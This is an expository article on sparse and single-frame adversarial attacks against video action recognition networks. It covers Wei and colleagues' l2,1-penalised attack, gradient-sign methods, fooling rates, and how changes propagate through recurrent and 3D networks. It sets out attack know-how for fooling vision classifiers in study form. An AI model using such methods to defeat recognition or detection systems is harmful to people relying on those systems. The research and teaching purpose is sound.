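# Sparse and key-frame adversarial perturbations against video action recognition models

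## Video classifiers, adversarial perturbations and how attacks are measured

Action recognition is the task of labelling a short video with the human action it shows, such as "playing violin" or "shaking hands". Since the mid-2010s, researchers have mostly used deep neural networks trained on large collections of labelled videos. A network that is accurate on ordinary footage can still fail on footage that someone has deliberately altered. An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute a small change to the pixels, often too faint for a viewer to notice, that makes the network output the wrong action. This change is called an *adversarial perturbation*, and an attack that relies on knowing the weights is a *white-box attack*.

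Image classifiers have the same weakness, and researchers studied it there first. Video adds the question of how much of the input an attacker must change. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, published what they believed to be the first attack designed for video, and found that altering one frame out of 40 was often enough to change the classification. Later attacks changed only the most sensitive frame, scattered pixels, or the colour tint of each frame. Most of this work concerns networks from 2014 to 2019. Video transformers and video-language models (which take video and text and answer in text) have since replaced them, but the older networks are simple enough to trace how a change in one frame affects the output.

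### From clip to label

A clip here is the fixed-length sequence of frames that a network reads at once. It is a four-dimensional array X, with T frames, H rows of pixels, W columns and C colour channels (three, for red, green and blue). Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, attacked a network that reads clips with T = 90, H = W = 224 and C = 3. Each of these clips contains about 13.5 million numbers, and each frame about 150,000.

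The classifier is a function with fixed weights that turns this array into K numbers, one for each action class. A final softmax step makes the numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

A clip usually covers only part of a video, so the common way to label a whole video is to run the network on several clips and average the results. In *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018) took ten clips spaced evenly through each video, cropped each in three ways, and averaged the 30 softmax outputs. An attack that changes the label of one clip therefore may not change the label of the whole video.

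### How the networks combine frames

**Per-frame network plus recurrent network.** This design borrows an image classifier, a convolutional neural network (CNN), and runs it on each frame separately to get a list of features x<sub>t</sub> for frame t. A recurrent neural network (RNN) then goes through these lists in order. In the plain or "vanilla" version, as Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, write it, the hidden state is

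$$h_t = g(W_{xh}x_t + W_{hh}h_{t-1} + b_h)$$

where g is a squashing function and the W's are learned weights. Since h<sub>t</sub> depends on h<sub>t−1</sub>, it depends on every earlier frame as well, and this is the route by which a change in one frame can affect the network's output for later, unaltered ones (propagation). Vanilla RNNs are hard to train over long spans, because the training signal fades as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a memory cell, with learned gates that set how much of the old content to keep and how much new content to write. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) does much the same with fewer parts. Designs also differ in where they read off the answer: Donahue and colleagues averaged the label probabilities over all frames, while Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, used only the output at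 the last frame when they tested an LSTM.

**Per-frame features with pooling.** A classifier can also drop the recurrent network and average the CNN's outputs over all frames. *Temporal Segment Networks* (2016), for example, scores short snippets from across the whole video and averages the scores evenly. *Beyond Short Snippets* (2015) includes a variant that takes the maximum over time instead of the mean. Neither operation depends on the order of the frames, so, as Carreira and Zisserman point out, such a model cannot tell opening a door from closing it. For an attacker, it matters more that the frames are combined only at the end. In an average over 40 frames, each frame contributes one fortieth of the result, and altering one does not change the features of the other 39.

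**3D convolutions.** An ordinary convolution slides a small square filter over an image. A 3D convolution slides a small block over the clip, so each output mixes neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels. *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* (Tran, Bourdev and colleagues, 2014) describes C3D, a network that reads 16 frames and uses 3×3×3 filters in all eight of its convolution layers. Tran and colleagues had first compared filters spanning 1, 3, 5 and 7 frames on the same benchmark. Filters spanning three frames worked best, and those spanning one frame, which amounts to handling each frame separately, were clearly worst.

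Carreira and Zisserman's I3D adapts image networks to video classification. They "inflated" each N×N filter into an N×N×N one by copying its weights N times along the time axis and dividing by N, so that a still image repeated as a video produces the same response as the image alone. The temporal receptive field, the span of input frames that can influence one internal value, grows from 7 frames in I3D's early layers to 99 near the output, which is more than the 64 frames the network trains on. Attack papers use the name I3D for different versions of the network. Pony and colleagues attacked one that reads 90 frames, and Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, attacked one that reads 32 and has a differently shaped first layer.

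Two later variants split the 3D filter into pieces that need less computation. R(2+1)D, from Tran, Wang and colleagues (2017) in *A Closer Look at Spatiotemporal Convolutions for Action Recognition*, applies a filter in space and then one in time, with an extra non-linear step between them. ir-CSN, from Tran, Wang and colleagues (2019) in *Video Classification with Channel-Separated Convolutional Networks*, instead uses 1×1×1 convolutions to mix channels (the parallel feature maps inside the network) at a single point in space and time, and 3×3×3 convolutions to mix neighbouring pixels and frames within each channel.

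SlowFast, introduced by Feichtenhofer and colleagues, runs two 3D networks in parallel on the same clip, which has 64 frames in their main example. The Slow pathway reads one frame in 16, four in all, and has many channels for recognising objects and scenes. The Fast pathway reads every second frame, 32 in all, and picks up motion with an eighth as many channels and about a fifth of the total computation. Lateral connections feed the Fast pathway's features into the Slow pathway at several depths. The network then averages each pathway's features over space and time and joins the two results for a single classifier. In the variant that Hwang and colleagues attacked, the Fast pathway reads 32 frames and the Slow pathway reads every fourth one of those.

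### Perturbations and the gradient-sign method

Let X̂ be the altered clip and E = X̂ − X the perturbation. An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the network labels X̂ differently from X. A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the network gives X̂ the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. The difference matters on datasets with many similar classes. Kinetics, which most of the later attacks use, has several swimming classes, so an untargeted attack succeeds even if it only changes one stroke to another.

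The standard tool is a piece of training machinery run in an unusual direction. Training computes the gradient of the loss J(X, y), which for these classifiers is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label y, and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. In the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, one step does it:

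$$E = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y))$$

Every pixel value moves by the same amount ε, the budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain how a small change to each input can have a large effect on a classifier's output. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with n while the change to each input stays at ε, so the total effect can be large for an image with 150,000 values. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold. If so, an attacker who can change only one frame of a 90-frame clip can shift the output a ninetieth as much as one who can change every frame, for the same ε and average weight, but still has as many values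 to work with as an attacker on a still image of the same size.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$X^{(0)} = X, \qquad X^{(n+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\left\{X^{(n)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_X J(X^{(n)}, y)\right)\right\}$$

$$\mathrm{Clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\{X'\} = \min\left\{255,\; X+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X-\varepsilon,\; X'\}\right\}$$

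The "Clip" function in the formula, which is unrelated to video clips, keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and inside the valid range of 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps with a step size α of 1 and a budget ε of 16. A targeted attack replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared one-step and iterated attacks on an image classifier, using 50,000 photographs. The one-step attack halved accuracy even at the smallest perturbation budgets (ε), while the iterated attacks did more damage with finer changes at the relevant budgets. The paper's later experiments kept to ε ≤ 16, since changes of that size look like slight noise if a viewer notices them at all. Hwang and colleagues later used ε values of 2, 4, 8 and 16 for video.

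Restricting the method to one frame takes almost no extra work. Hwang and colleagues computed the loss on the whole clip, took its gradient with respect to the chosen frame's pixels, and changed only that frame, in 30 steps of size ε/30.

Perturbation budgets from different papers are comparable only on the same pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues give ε = 0.007 for their best-known image example, which corresponds to one step on the 0–255 scale, while Pony and colleagues use pixel values between −1 and 1.

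### Three ways to measure a perturbation

The gradient-sign attacks set a hard limit on size. Wei and colleagues and Pony and colleagues instead ran an optimiser that raises the loss while paying a penalty for size, and there the choice of measure shapes the result. For a perturbation E with frames E<sub>1</sub> to E<sub>T</sub>, the three common norms are:

$$\|E\|_\infty = \max_i |E_i|, \qquad \|E\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i E_i^2}, \qquad \|E\|_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|E_t\|_2$$

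In the first two, i runs over every pixel value in the clip. The ℓ∞ norm, which ε limits, is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The ℓ2,1 norm is the sum of the ℓ2 norms of each frame's change.

The ℓ2,1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the ℓ2 lengths of its frames. If a perturbation with a total ℓ2 norm of 1 sits entirely in one frame, its ℓ2,1 norm is also 1. If it is spread evenly over four frames, each has length ½, because 4 × (½)² = 1, and the ℓ2,1 norm is 4 × ½ = 2, although the ℓ2 norm is still 1. In general, spreading it evenly over k frames gives an ℓ2,1 norm of √k, or about 6.3 for a 40-frame clip. Penalising the ℓ2,1 norm therefore pushes the optimiser towards altering a few frames and leaving the perturbation at or near zero in the rest.

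The ℓ∞ norm does not reflect how many frames an attack changes. If an attack changes every pixel of one frame by 8, the ℓ∞ norm is 8. If it does the same to all 32 frames of a clip, the ℓ∞ norm is still 8, but the ℓ2 norm is about 5.7 times larger and the ℓ2,1 norm is 32 times larger. When a one-frame attack and a whole-clip attack share the same ε, the whole-clip attack therefore changes the video far more.

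### Datasets

The datasets that recur in this research are UCF101, HMDB51 and Kinetics-400. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) presents 13,320 short YouTube videos of 101 actions, at 25 frames per second and 7.21 seconds long on average, or about 180 frames. *HMDB* (Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues, 2011) covers 51 actions in clips from films and the web. The UCF101 paper gives HMDB51's size as 6,766 videos, while the official page, Serre Lab's *HMDB51*, gives 6,849. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) introduced the much larger Kinetics-400, which has one clip of about ten seconds from each of 306,245 YouTube videos, with at least 400 clips for each of 400 actions. The paper also notes that all of UCF101 comes from only about 2,500 source videos, so many of its clips show the same person in the same place. Later versions of Kinetics have 600 and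 700 classes, and *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) describes the latest, but Hwang and colleagues and Pony and colleagues both used the 400-class version.

Carreira and Zisserman measured several of the designs on all three datasets. These are the percentages of test videos that each labelled correctly from colour frames alone:

| Design | UCF101 | HMDB51 | Kinetics-400 |
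|---|---|---|---|
| Per-frame CNN, predictions averaged | 83.6 | 43.2 | 62.2 |
| Per-frame CNN + LSTM | 81.0 | 36.0 | 63.3 |
| C3D-style 3D network | 51.6 | 24.3 | 56.1 |
| I3D | 84.5 | 49.8 | 71.1 |

The C3D-style network is at a disadvantage because it is the only one not pretrained on photographs. In the first two rows, a model that ignores frame order does about as well as one with an LSTM, and better on the two smaller datasets, which suggests that single frames contain much of the evidence for the label. If so, an attacker who alters one frame has to outweigh the evidence in all the unaltered frames.

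### Fooling rate and temporal sparsity

The main score for an attack is its fooling rate, the share of attacked videos that the network labels wrongly. This rate depends on which videos are counted. The LSTM network in the table mislabels 36.7% of unaltered Kinetics videos, so an attack that changed nothing would have a fooling rate of 36.7% on the full test set. For this reason, most papers attack only videos that the model first labels correctly. Pony and colleagues removed the misclassified videos beforehand, and Hwang and colleagues define their attack as starting from a correctly classified clip. Wei and colleagues do not state whether they excluded misclassified videos, so their rates may not be fully comparable with later ones.

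The second score is temporal sparsity, the share of frames that the attacker leaves unaltered. Wei and colleagues define it as S = K/T, with K clean frames out of T. One altered frame in a 40-frame clip gives 97.5%, four give 90% and eight give 80%. The figure depends on clip length, so one altered frame gives 96.9% in a 32-frame clip and 93.75% in a 16-frame one. It also doesn't measure how strongly the attacker changed the frames, so it means little without a perturbation budget or norm.

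Attackers want high sparsity for three reasons. First, altering fewer frames takes less computation. Wei and colleagues timed one optimisation step at 2.853 seconds with every frame altered and 0.0947 seconds with one frame altered, about 30 times faster. Second, there is less to notice, since a single altered frame is on screen for 40 milliseconds at 25 frames per second and 33 milliseconds at 30. Third, someone who can tamper with a video stream only for a moment can still alter a frame or two.

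Pony and colleagues reject the second reason. They argue that an isolated altered frame is an unnatural pattern, which viewers and detectors built to find perturbations in single images can spot more easily. They instead spread a faint colour change over every frame.

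## Penalising altered frames: the first sparse attack

Wei and colleagues concentrated the perturbation in as few frames as they could, two years before Pony and colleagues spread a colour change over every frame. They released the attack as a preprint in March 2018 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2019 with a fourth author, Sha Yuan. They attacked CNN-plus-RNN networks and penalised the perturbation's size instead of setting a fixed budget ε.

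### The objective

Let p<sub>y</sub>(X̂) be the probability that the network gives to the true label y when it reads the altered clip. For one video, the attack looks for the perturbation E that minimises

$$\lambda\|E\|_{2,1} - \log\bigl(1 - p_y(X+E)\bigr)$$

The constant λ sets the weight given to the perturbation's size relative to its success in fooling the network. The log term, including its minus sign, is 4.6 when the network gives the true label a probability of 0.99, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 0.1 at a probability of 0.1. Minimising the expression therefore lowers the probability of the true label and keeps the sum of the perturbation's per-frame norms small.

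Wei and colleagues call log(1 − p) the cross-entropy function, but the usual cross-entropy loss, which gradient-sign attacks raise, is −log p. The two behave differently when the network is confident. The derivative with respect to the network's raw score for the true class, before the softmax, is p for −log(1 − p) and −(1 − p) for −log p. On a clip that the network labels correctly with probability 0.99, this attack therefore starts with a derivative of 0.99, while an attack on −log p would start with one of size 0.01. A small gradient doesn't matter to gradient-sign attacks, which use only its sign, but an attack that weighs the loss against a penalty needs a gradient large enough to outweigh the penalty.

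For a targeted attack, the attacker's chosen label y* replaces the true one and the sign of the loss term flips:

$$\lambda\|E\|_{2,1} + \log\bigl(1 - p_{y^*}(X+E)\bigr)$$

Now the derivative has size p<sub>y*</sub>, the probability of the target action, which is close to zero on a clean clip. The loss gradient therefore starts small and grows as the attack progresses. Wei and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) as evidence that their loss works well, which is odd, because Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions for targeted attacks on images and found that cross-entropy did worst. They attributed this to the same kind of growth. The average gradient of the loss was about 500,000 times larger at the nearest adversarial image than at the original one, so no single weight suited the whole search. Their own attack chose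 a separate weight for each image, using 20 rounds of binary search.

Wei and colleagues tuned λ on the training videos and then kept it constant. They do not give its value, and they report no results for the targeted version. I expect the targeted attack to be much harder than the untargeted one with a constant λ.

### Why the penalty empties whole frames

The ℓ2,1 norm adds up the lengths of the frames' changes, so its gradient separates by frame. For comparison, the squared ℓ2 norm stands beside it:

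$$\frac{\partial \|E\|_{2,1}}{\partial E_t} = \frac{E_t}{\|E_t\|_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \|E\|_2^2}{\partial E_t} = 2E_t$$

The left side is a vector divided by its own length, so its length is always 1. The ℓ2,1 penalty therefore pulls a frame's change towards zero with the same strength, λ, whether the change is large or small. The squared penalty, on the right, pulls less as the change shrinks. At a length of 0.01, the ℓ2,1 penalty still pulls with strength λ, and the squared penalty with only 0.02λ.

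A frame is altered only if the change lowers the loss term by more than it raises the penalty. Let g<sub>t</sub> be the gradient of the loss term with respect to frame t when that frame is unaltered. A small change of length δ to the frame can lower the loss term by about ‖g<sub>t</sub>‖δ. The ℓ2,1 penalty rises by λδ, so the frame stays unaltered unless ‖g<sub>t</sub>‖ is larger than λ. The squared penalty rises by λδ², which is smaller than ‖g<sub>t</sub>‖δ for any small enough δ, so every frame with any influence on the output receives at least a slight change.

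The plain ℓ2 norm of the whole clip, which Wei and colleagues used for comparison, has the same drawback. Its gradient in frame t, E<sub>t</sub>/‖E‖<sub>2</sub>, shrinks as the change to that frame becomes small relative to the rest.

The group lasso uses this kind of penalty to drop whole groups of variables from a statistical model. Deleu and Bengio (2021), in *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning*, use it to remove groups of weights from neural networks. They note that practitioners usually scale λ by the square root of the group's size, so that size doesn't bias which groups are removed. Frames all have the same number of pixels, so one λ works for the whole clip.

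### The shrinkage rule

An optimiser designed for such penalties handles the loss and the penalty in separate steps. It first takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss, with step size α, and then shrinks each frame as a block:

$$V_t = E_t - \alpha g_t, \qquad E_t \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\alpha\lambda}{\|V_t\|_2}\right)V_t$$

Here g<sub>t</sub> is the loss gradient at the current perturbation. The shrinking step computes the frame Z that minimises ½‖Z − V<sub>t</sub>‖² + αλ‖Z‖, which keeps Z close to V<sub>t</sub> while penalising its length. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) solves this by reducing it to a problem in one variable. Among all frames of a given length γ, the nearest to V<sub>t</sub> is the one pointing in the same direction, so only the length remains to be chosen. The best length minimises ½(γ − ‖V<sub>t</sub>‖)² + αλγ, which gives γ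 = ‖V<sub>t</sub>‖ − αλ, or zero if that number is negative.

So the rule subtracts a fixed amount from the length of every frame's perturbation and removes any perturbation shorter than that amount. The table below shows the result for three frames with αλ = 0.5. The last column shows the same kind of step for the squared penalty, which divides every length by 1 + 2αλ.

| Length before | After the ℓ2,1 step | After the squared-ℓ2 step |
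|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

All the perturbation values in a frame reach zero together, as *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders* (2021) points out for groups in general. Penalising each pixel value separately (the ℓ1 norm) would leave scattered pixels altered in many frames. The ℓ2,1 rule also shrinks the perturbation in the remaining frames at every step, so it ends up fainter than the loss alone would make it. This makes the changes harder to see but also weakens the attack.

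### Adam and the starting value

Wei and colleagues did not use the shrinkage rule. They gave the whole objective to Adam, the general-purpose optimiser that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced for training networks. Adam keeps a running average m̂ of each value's gradient and another, v̂, of the squared gradient. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its update is

$$E \leftarrow E - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

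The scale of the gradient cancels in the fraction, so each value moves by at most about α per step.

This creates two difficulties with the ℓ2,1 norm at zero. An attack would naturally start with no perturbation, but then E<sub>t</sub>/‖E<sub>t</sub>‖ is zero divided by zero, and the software returns "not a number". Wei and colleagues avoided this by starting every value at 0.0001. In a colour frame of 224×224 pixels, that gives the perturbation a length of about 0.04, which is large enough for the division to work. But every frame then begins slightly altered, and the optimiser has to bring the unneeded perturbations back down. The shrinkage rule can start from exactly zero, and a frame's perturbation then becomes nonzero only if its loss gradient is longer than λ.

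The other difficulty comes at the end of the search. When a step carries a value past zero, the penalty pushes it back, so the value hovers around zero without settling there. Deleu and Bengio write that methods of this sort typically find solutions that are not sparse, and that users often delete the small groups afterwards. Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, show the effect on a two-variable problem with a closely related penalty, where plain gradient descent fails to converge to the true minimum at zero.

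The plots in Wei and colleagues' paper fit this account. In one example, the attack makes the model classify a video of a baby crawling as "playing basketball". The average change falls over the clip and, by their description, is almost zero in the last 20 frames. With the plain ℓ2 norm, the change also declines over time but does not become sparse. The penalty treats all frames alike, so the bias towards early frames must come from the loss gradient, which favours them because a recurrent network carries an early change forward into later frames.

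Kolb and colleagues offer a way round the problem that would suit this attack. They write each group as a vector multiplied by a scalar gate, and put an ordinary squared penalty on both. For a frame, that means

$$E_t = \gamma_t\,\omega_t, \qquad \text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|\omega_t\|_2^2 + \gamma_t^2\right)$$

The smallest value this penalty can take for a given E<sub>t</sub> is λ‖E<sub>t</sub>‖<sub>2</sub>, so the new problem has the same local minima as the original. Its gradient is defined at zero, and Adam can optimise it directly. Kolb and colleagues tested the idea on network weights, not on adversarial perturbations.

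### The temporal mask and the universal version

A more basic limitation is that λ controls the number of altered frames only indirectly. A larger λ leaves fewer frames altered, but the attacker cannot ask for exactly four. For this, Wei and colleagues added a binary mask M, an array the size of the clip that contains only ones in the frames the attacker may alter and only zeros in the others. The full objective, for N videos with true labels y<sub>i</sub>, is

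$$\lambda\|M \cdot E\|_{2,1} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\bigl(1 - p_{y_i}(X_i + M\cdot E)\bigr)$$

The product M·E is elementwise, so the change to a masked frame is exactly zero, however Adam updates E. *FMM-Attack* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) later reused both the penalty and the mask against video-language models.

With N = 1, this is the attack on a single video. With many videos and one shared E, it yields a universal perturbation, which the attacker can compute once and then add to videos not used in the optimisation. Wei and colleagues computed one on UCF101's training set, and it fooled the network on 100% of the training videos and 95.2% of the test videos. It is unclear which penalty produced these results. Just before this experiment, they say they use the plain ℓ2 norm on the first 20 frames by default, but the figure they cite for pictures of the universal perturbations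 was made with the ℓ2,1 norm.

### Fooling rate against the number of altered frames

For their main experiment, Wei and colleagues took 40-frame clips from the UCF101 test set and used the mask to allow changes in 40, 8, 4 or 1 frames. They also report a mean absolute perturbation, P, for each setting.

| Frames altered | Sparsity | Fooling rate | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 100% | 0.0698 |
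| 8 | 80% | 100% | 0.6145 |
| 4 | 90% | 91.8% | 1.0504 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 59.7% | 1.9319 |

Altering four frames fools the network almost as often as altering 40, and altering just one fools it on more than half of the videos. Wei and colleagues conclude that eight is the smallest number of altered frames that gives a 100% fooling rate. However, they did not test five, six or seven, which might also be enough. They do not say which recurrent network the table describes.

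The frames in the table are the "top" frames, which elsewhere in the paper means the first frames in the clip. The 59.7% is therefore the result for one fixed position, as the attacker did not search for the most vulnerable frames. Under the same conditions, an attacker who chose the best frame for each video would do at least as well, and probably better.

The ℓ2,1 norm also contributes nothing to the one-frame result. When the mask allows changes to only one frame, the sum over frames has one term, so ‖M·E‖<sub>2,1</sub> equals the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation to that frame. The paper's best-known number, quoted in its abstract, is therefore what an ordinary ℓ2 attack on the first frame would give. When the mask allows changes to four or eight frames, the two penalties differ, and the ℓ2,1 norm can leave some of those frames unchanged.

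When Wei and colleagues limited the perturbation to the first 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames, the plain ℓ2 norm fooled the network more often than the ℓ2,1 norm. They attribute this to the ℓ2,1 norm leaving some of the chosen frames nearly unaltered, so that less of the change reaches the clean frames that follow. They used the ℓ2 norm for the experiments after that. The ℓ2,1 norm is useful for discovering that altering a few frames is enough, but once the attacker has chosen those frames, there is no reason to push the changes in them towards zero.

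### Which pixels the mean covers

P rises about 28-fold from the top row of the table to the bottom. Wei and colleagues define it as

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\mathbf{r}_i|$$

where **r**<sub>i</sub> is the change to pixel i, a vector of three colour values, and N, which here no longer counts videos, is "the number of pixels". They do not say whether that means the pixels of the whole clip or only those of the altered frames. The two readings give very different pictures of the attack:

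| Frames altered | Mean change per altered pixel, if P covers altered frames only | Same, if P covers all 40 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 77.3 |

Wei and colleagues do not state the pixel scale either, but a mean of 1.93 makes sense only on a scale from 0 to 255, because the largest possible colour change on a scale from 0 to 1 is √3, or about 1.73. If the mean covered all frames, the altered frame's mean change would be 77, which would be plain to see. They say that viewers cannot tell the altered frame from the original, so the mean more likely covers altered frames only.

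On that reading, altering fewer frames does not always reduce the total change to the video. The mean changes of the altered frames add up to 2.8 for the whole-clip attack, 4.9 for eight frames, 4.2 for four and 1.9 for one. Fooling the network on every video takes a larger total change with eight frames than with all 40. Altering a single frame gives a lower total, but also a lower fooling rate.

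The mean change of 0.07 in the top row raises a separate doubt. Ordinary video frames store whole numbers, so saving a frame erases any change of less than half a step. With a mean of 0.07, at most about one pixel in seven can have changed by half a step or more. Wei and colleagues do not mention rounding, and their 100% for the whole-clip attack may hold only while the perturbation stays in memory as fractions. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images to whole numbers before counting successes, and observed that rounding slightly degrades an attack with very small changes. Rounding is less of a risk for the stronger change in a single frame.

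*Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models* (2021) uses the same score but defines sparsity by counting unaltered pixels, whereas Wei and colleagues count unaltered frames. The two papers' sparsity percentages are therefore not comparable.

### What an iteration costs

Wei and colleagues timed one iteration of the optimiser at five levels of sparsity. Dividing by the number of altered frames shows how closely the cost follows that number:

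| Frames altered | Seconds per iteration | Seconds per altered frame |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.853 | 0.071 |
| 20 | 1.367 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.612 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.346 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.0947 | 0.095 |

The computation time per frame is nearly constant down to five frames. It is higher for one frame, possibly because each iteration also takes a small fixed amount of time.

The timings are for a procedure that shortens the clip. The attacker computes the perturbation on the first few frames as if they were the whole video, then puts the altered frames back before the network reads the full clip. A mask alone would save less time, because the recurrent network would still have to process all 40 frames in every iteration. Wei and colleagues give neither the number of iterations nor the hardware, so the table shows relative computation times, not how long an attack takes.

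### The preprint and the published version

The 2018 preprint and the AAAI paper have the same numbers in all four results tables, including the fooling rates and timings above. They differ in presentation, in one added experiment and in the claim to be first.

The preprint states the objective for a general ℓ<sub>p</sub> norm and then chooses the ℓ2,1 norm, while the published version uses the ℓ2,1 norm from the start. The published version also adds a paragraph explaining that, without the mask, the optimisation would determine how many frames to alter. A new experiment applies the mask to randomly chosen frames instead of the first ones. Wei and colleagues show four videos on which this works, at different levels of sparsity, but give no fooling rate. This is evidence that the attack does not depend on altering the start of the clip, though four examples cannot show how much the position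 matters.

In the published version, Wei and colleagues claim to be first only among white-box attacks. They acknowledge earlier work by Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran, who in 2017 fooled Google's commercial video-labelling service by inserting material into videos, without a gradient-based method.

The published version also argues more strongly for the ℓ2,1 norm, saying that it makes a change spread well through a recurrent network and that the spread under the plain ℓ2 norm is limited. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison a few pages later, where the ℓ2 norm fools the network more often and becomes the default.

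## How a change in one frame affects the rest of the clip

Wei and colleagues attribute the success of altering a few early frames to the recurrent network, which carries the change forward to later frames. 3D convolutions also pass a change from one frame to others, but in both directions and only over a limited distance. A network that averages per-frame features doesn't pass changes between frames, yet the attack still fooled one such network on 87.3% of videos, so propagation can't be the whole explanation.

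### Propagation through a recurrent state

In a plain RNN, a small change to the features x<sub>s</sub> of frame s changes the hidden state h<sub>s</sub>, which changes h<sub>s+1</sub>, and so on to the end of the clip. By the chain rule, the effect on a later state is a product with one factor for each step:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_s} = \left(D_t W_{hh}\right)\left(D_{t-1} W_{hh}\right)\cdots\left(D_{s+1} W_{hh}\right)\, D_s W_{xh}$$

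D<sub>i</sub> is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of the squashing function g at step i. Each factor D<sub>i</sub>W<sub>hh</sub> is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one state with respect to the previous one. A change passes through t − s of these Jacobians between frame s and frame t.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) used this product in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* to explain why RNNs are hard to train. A product of many matrices tends to shrink towards zero or grow very large. If every Jacobian shrinks vectors to at most a fraction η of their length, at most η<sup>t−s</sup> of the effect is left after t − s steps. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than ¼, so in a sigmoid network the effect fades unless W<sub>hh</sub> can stretch some vector at least fourfold. The training signal passes backwards through the same Jacobians that carry a perturbation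 forwards, so a network that cannot learn from distant frames will also pass on small changes to those frames only weakly.

A network with a single hidden value and no squashing function is enough to show how this affects an attack:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad t = 1, \dots, 40$$

Adding 1 to x<sub>s</sub> adds 0.9<sup>t−s</sup> to every state from frame s onwards, and nothing to earlier states. If the change is in the first frame, only 0.9<sup>39</sup> ≈ 0.016 of it remains in the last state. Added up over all 40 states, however, its effect is

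$$\sum_{t=1}^{40} 0.9^{\,t-1} = \frac{1-0.9^{40}}{1-0.9} \approx 9.85$$

The same change to the last frame affects only the last state, by 1. The frame that matters most to an attacker therefore depends on how the network turns its 40 states into one label. The table gives the effect of adding 1 at five different frames:

| Altered frame | On the last state | On the sum of all states | On a sum with weights rising from 0 to 1 |
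|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 9.85 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 9.62 | 4.27 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 8.91 | 5.88 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 6.86 | 5.83 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers have used all three of these rules. Carreira and Zisserman's LSTM takes its label from the last frame alone, and the network that Wei and colleagues attacked averages over frames, which is the sum divided by 40. *Beyond Short Snippets* reports tests of both, along with the rising weights and a maximum over time, and the four accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. In the one-value network, though, the most sensitive frame is at the end of the clip with the last-frame rule, at the beginning with the sum, and around frame 25 with the rising weights.

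This explains why Wei and colleagues' attack barely changes the end of the clip, but it doesn't fully explain why the perturbation is concentrated in the first few frames. In the column for the sum, frame 20 has 90% of the influence of frame 1. The ℓ2,1 penalty amplifies this small difference. It grows at the same rate with the length of the change in any frame, so the attacker gains the most by changing the frame with the largest gradient. If the gradients stayed fixed as the perturbation grew, the best choice would be to put the entire change into frame 1. Under a plain ℓ2 penalty, each frame's change would be proportional to its gradient, so frame 20 would change 90% as much as frame 1, and frame 40 about a tenth as much. Wei and colleagues' plots fit this pattern, since the perturbation shrinks along the clip under both norms but falls almost to zero only under ℓ2,1.

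An LSTM can preserve a change for longer. Apart from the memory cell's influence on the gates, each frame multiplies a change in the cell by the forget gate's value, f<sub>t</sub>, which lies between 0 and 1. If the gate stays at 0.99, about 68% of a change at the first frame survives to frame 40, and the summed effect is about 33 instead of 9.85. But the gate depends on the current frame's features, so an unaltered frame can close it and erase much of the change.

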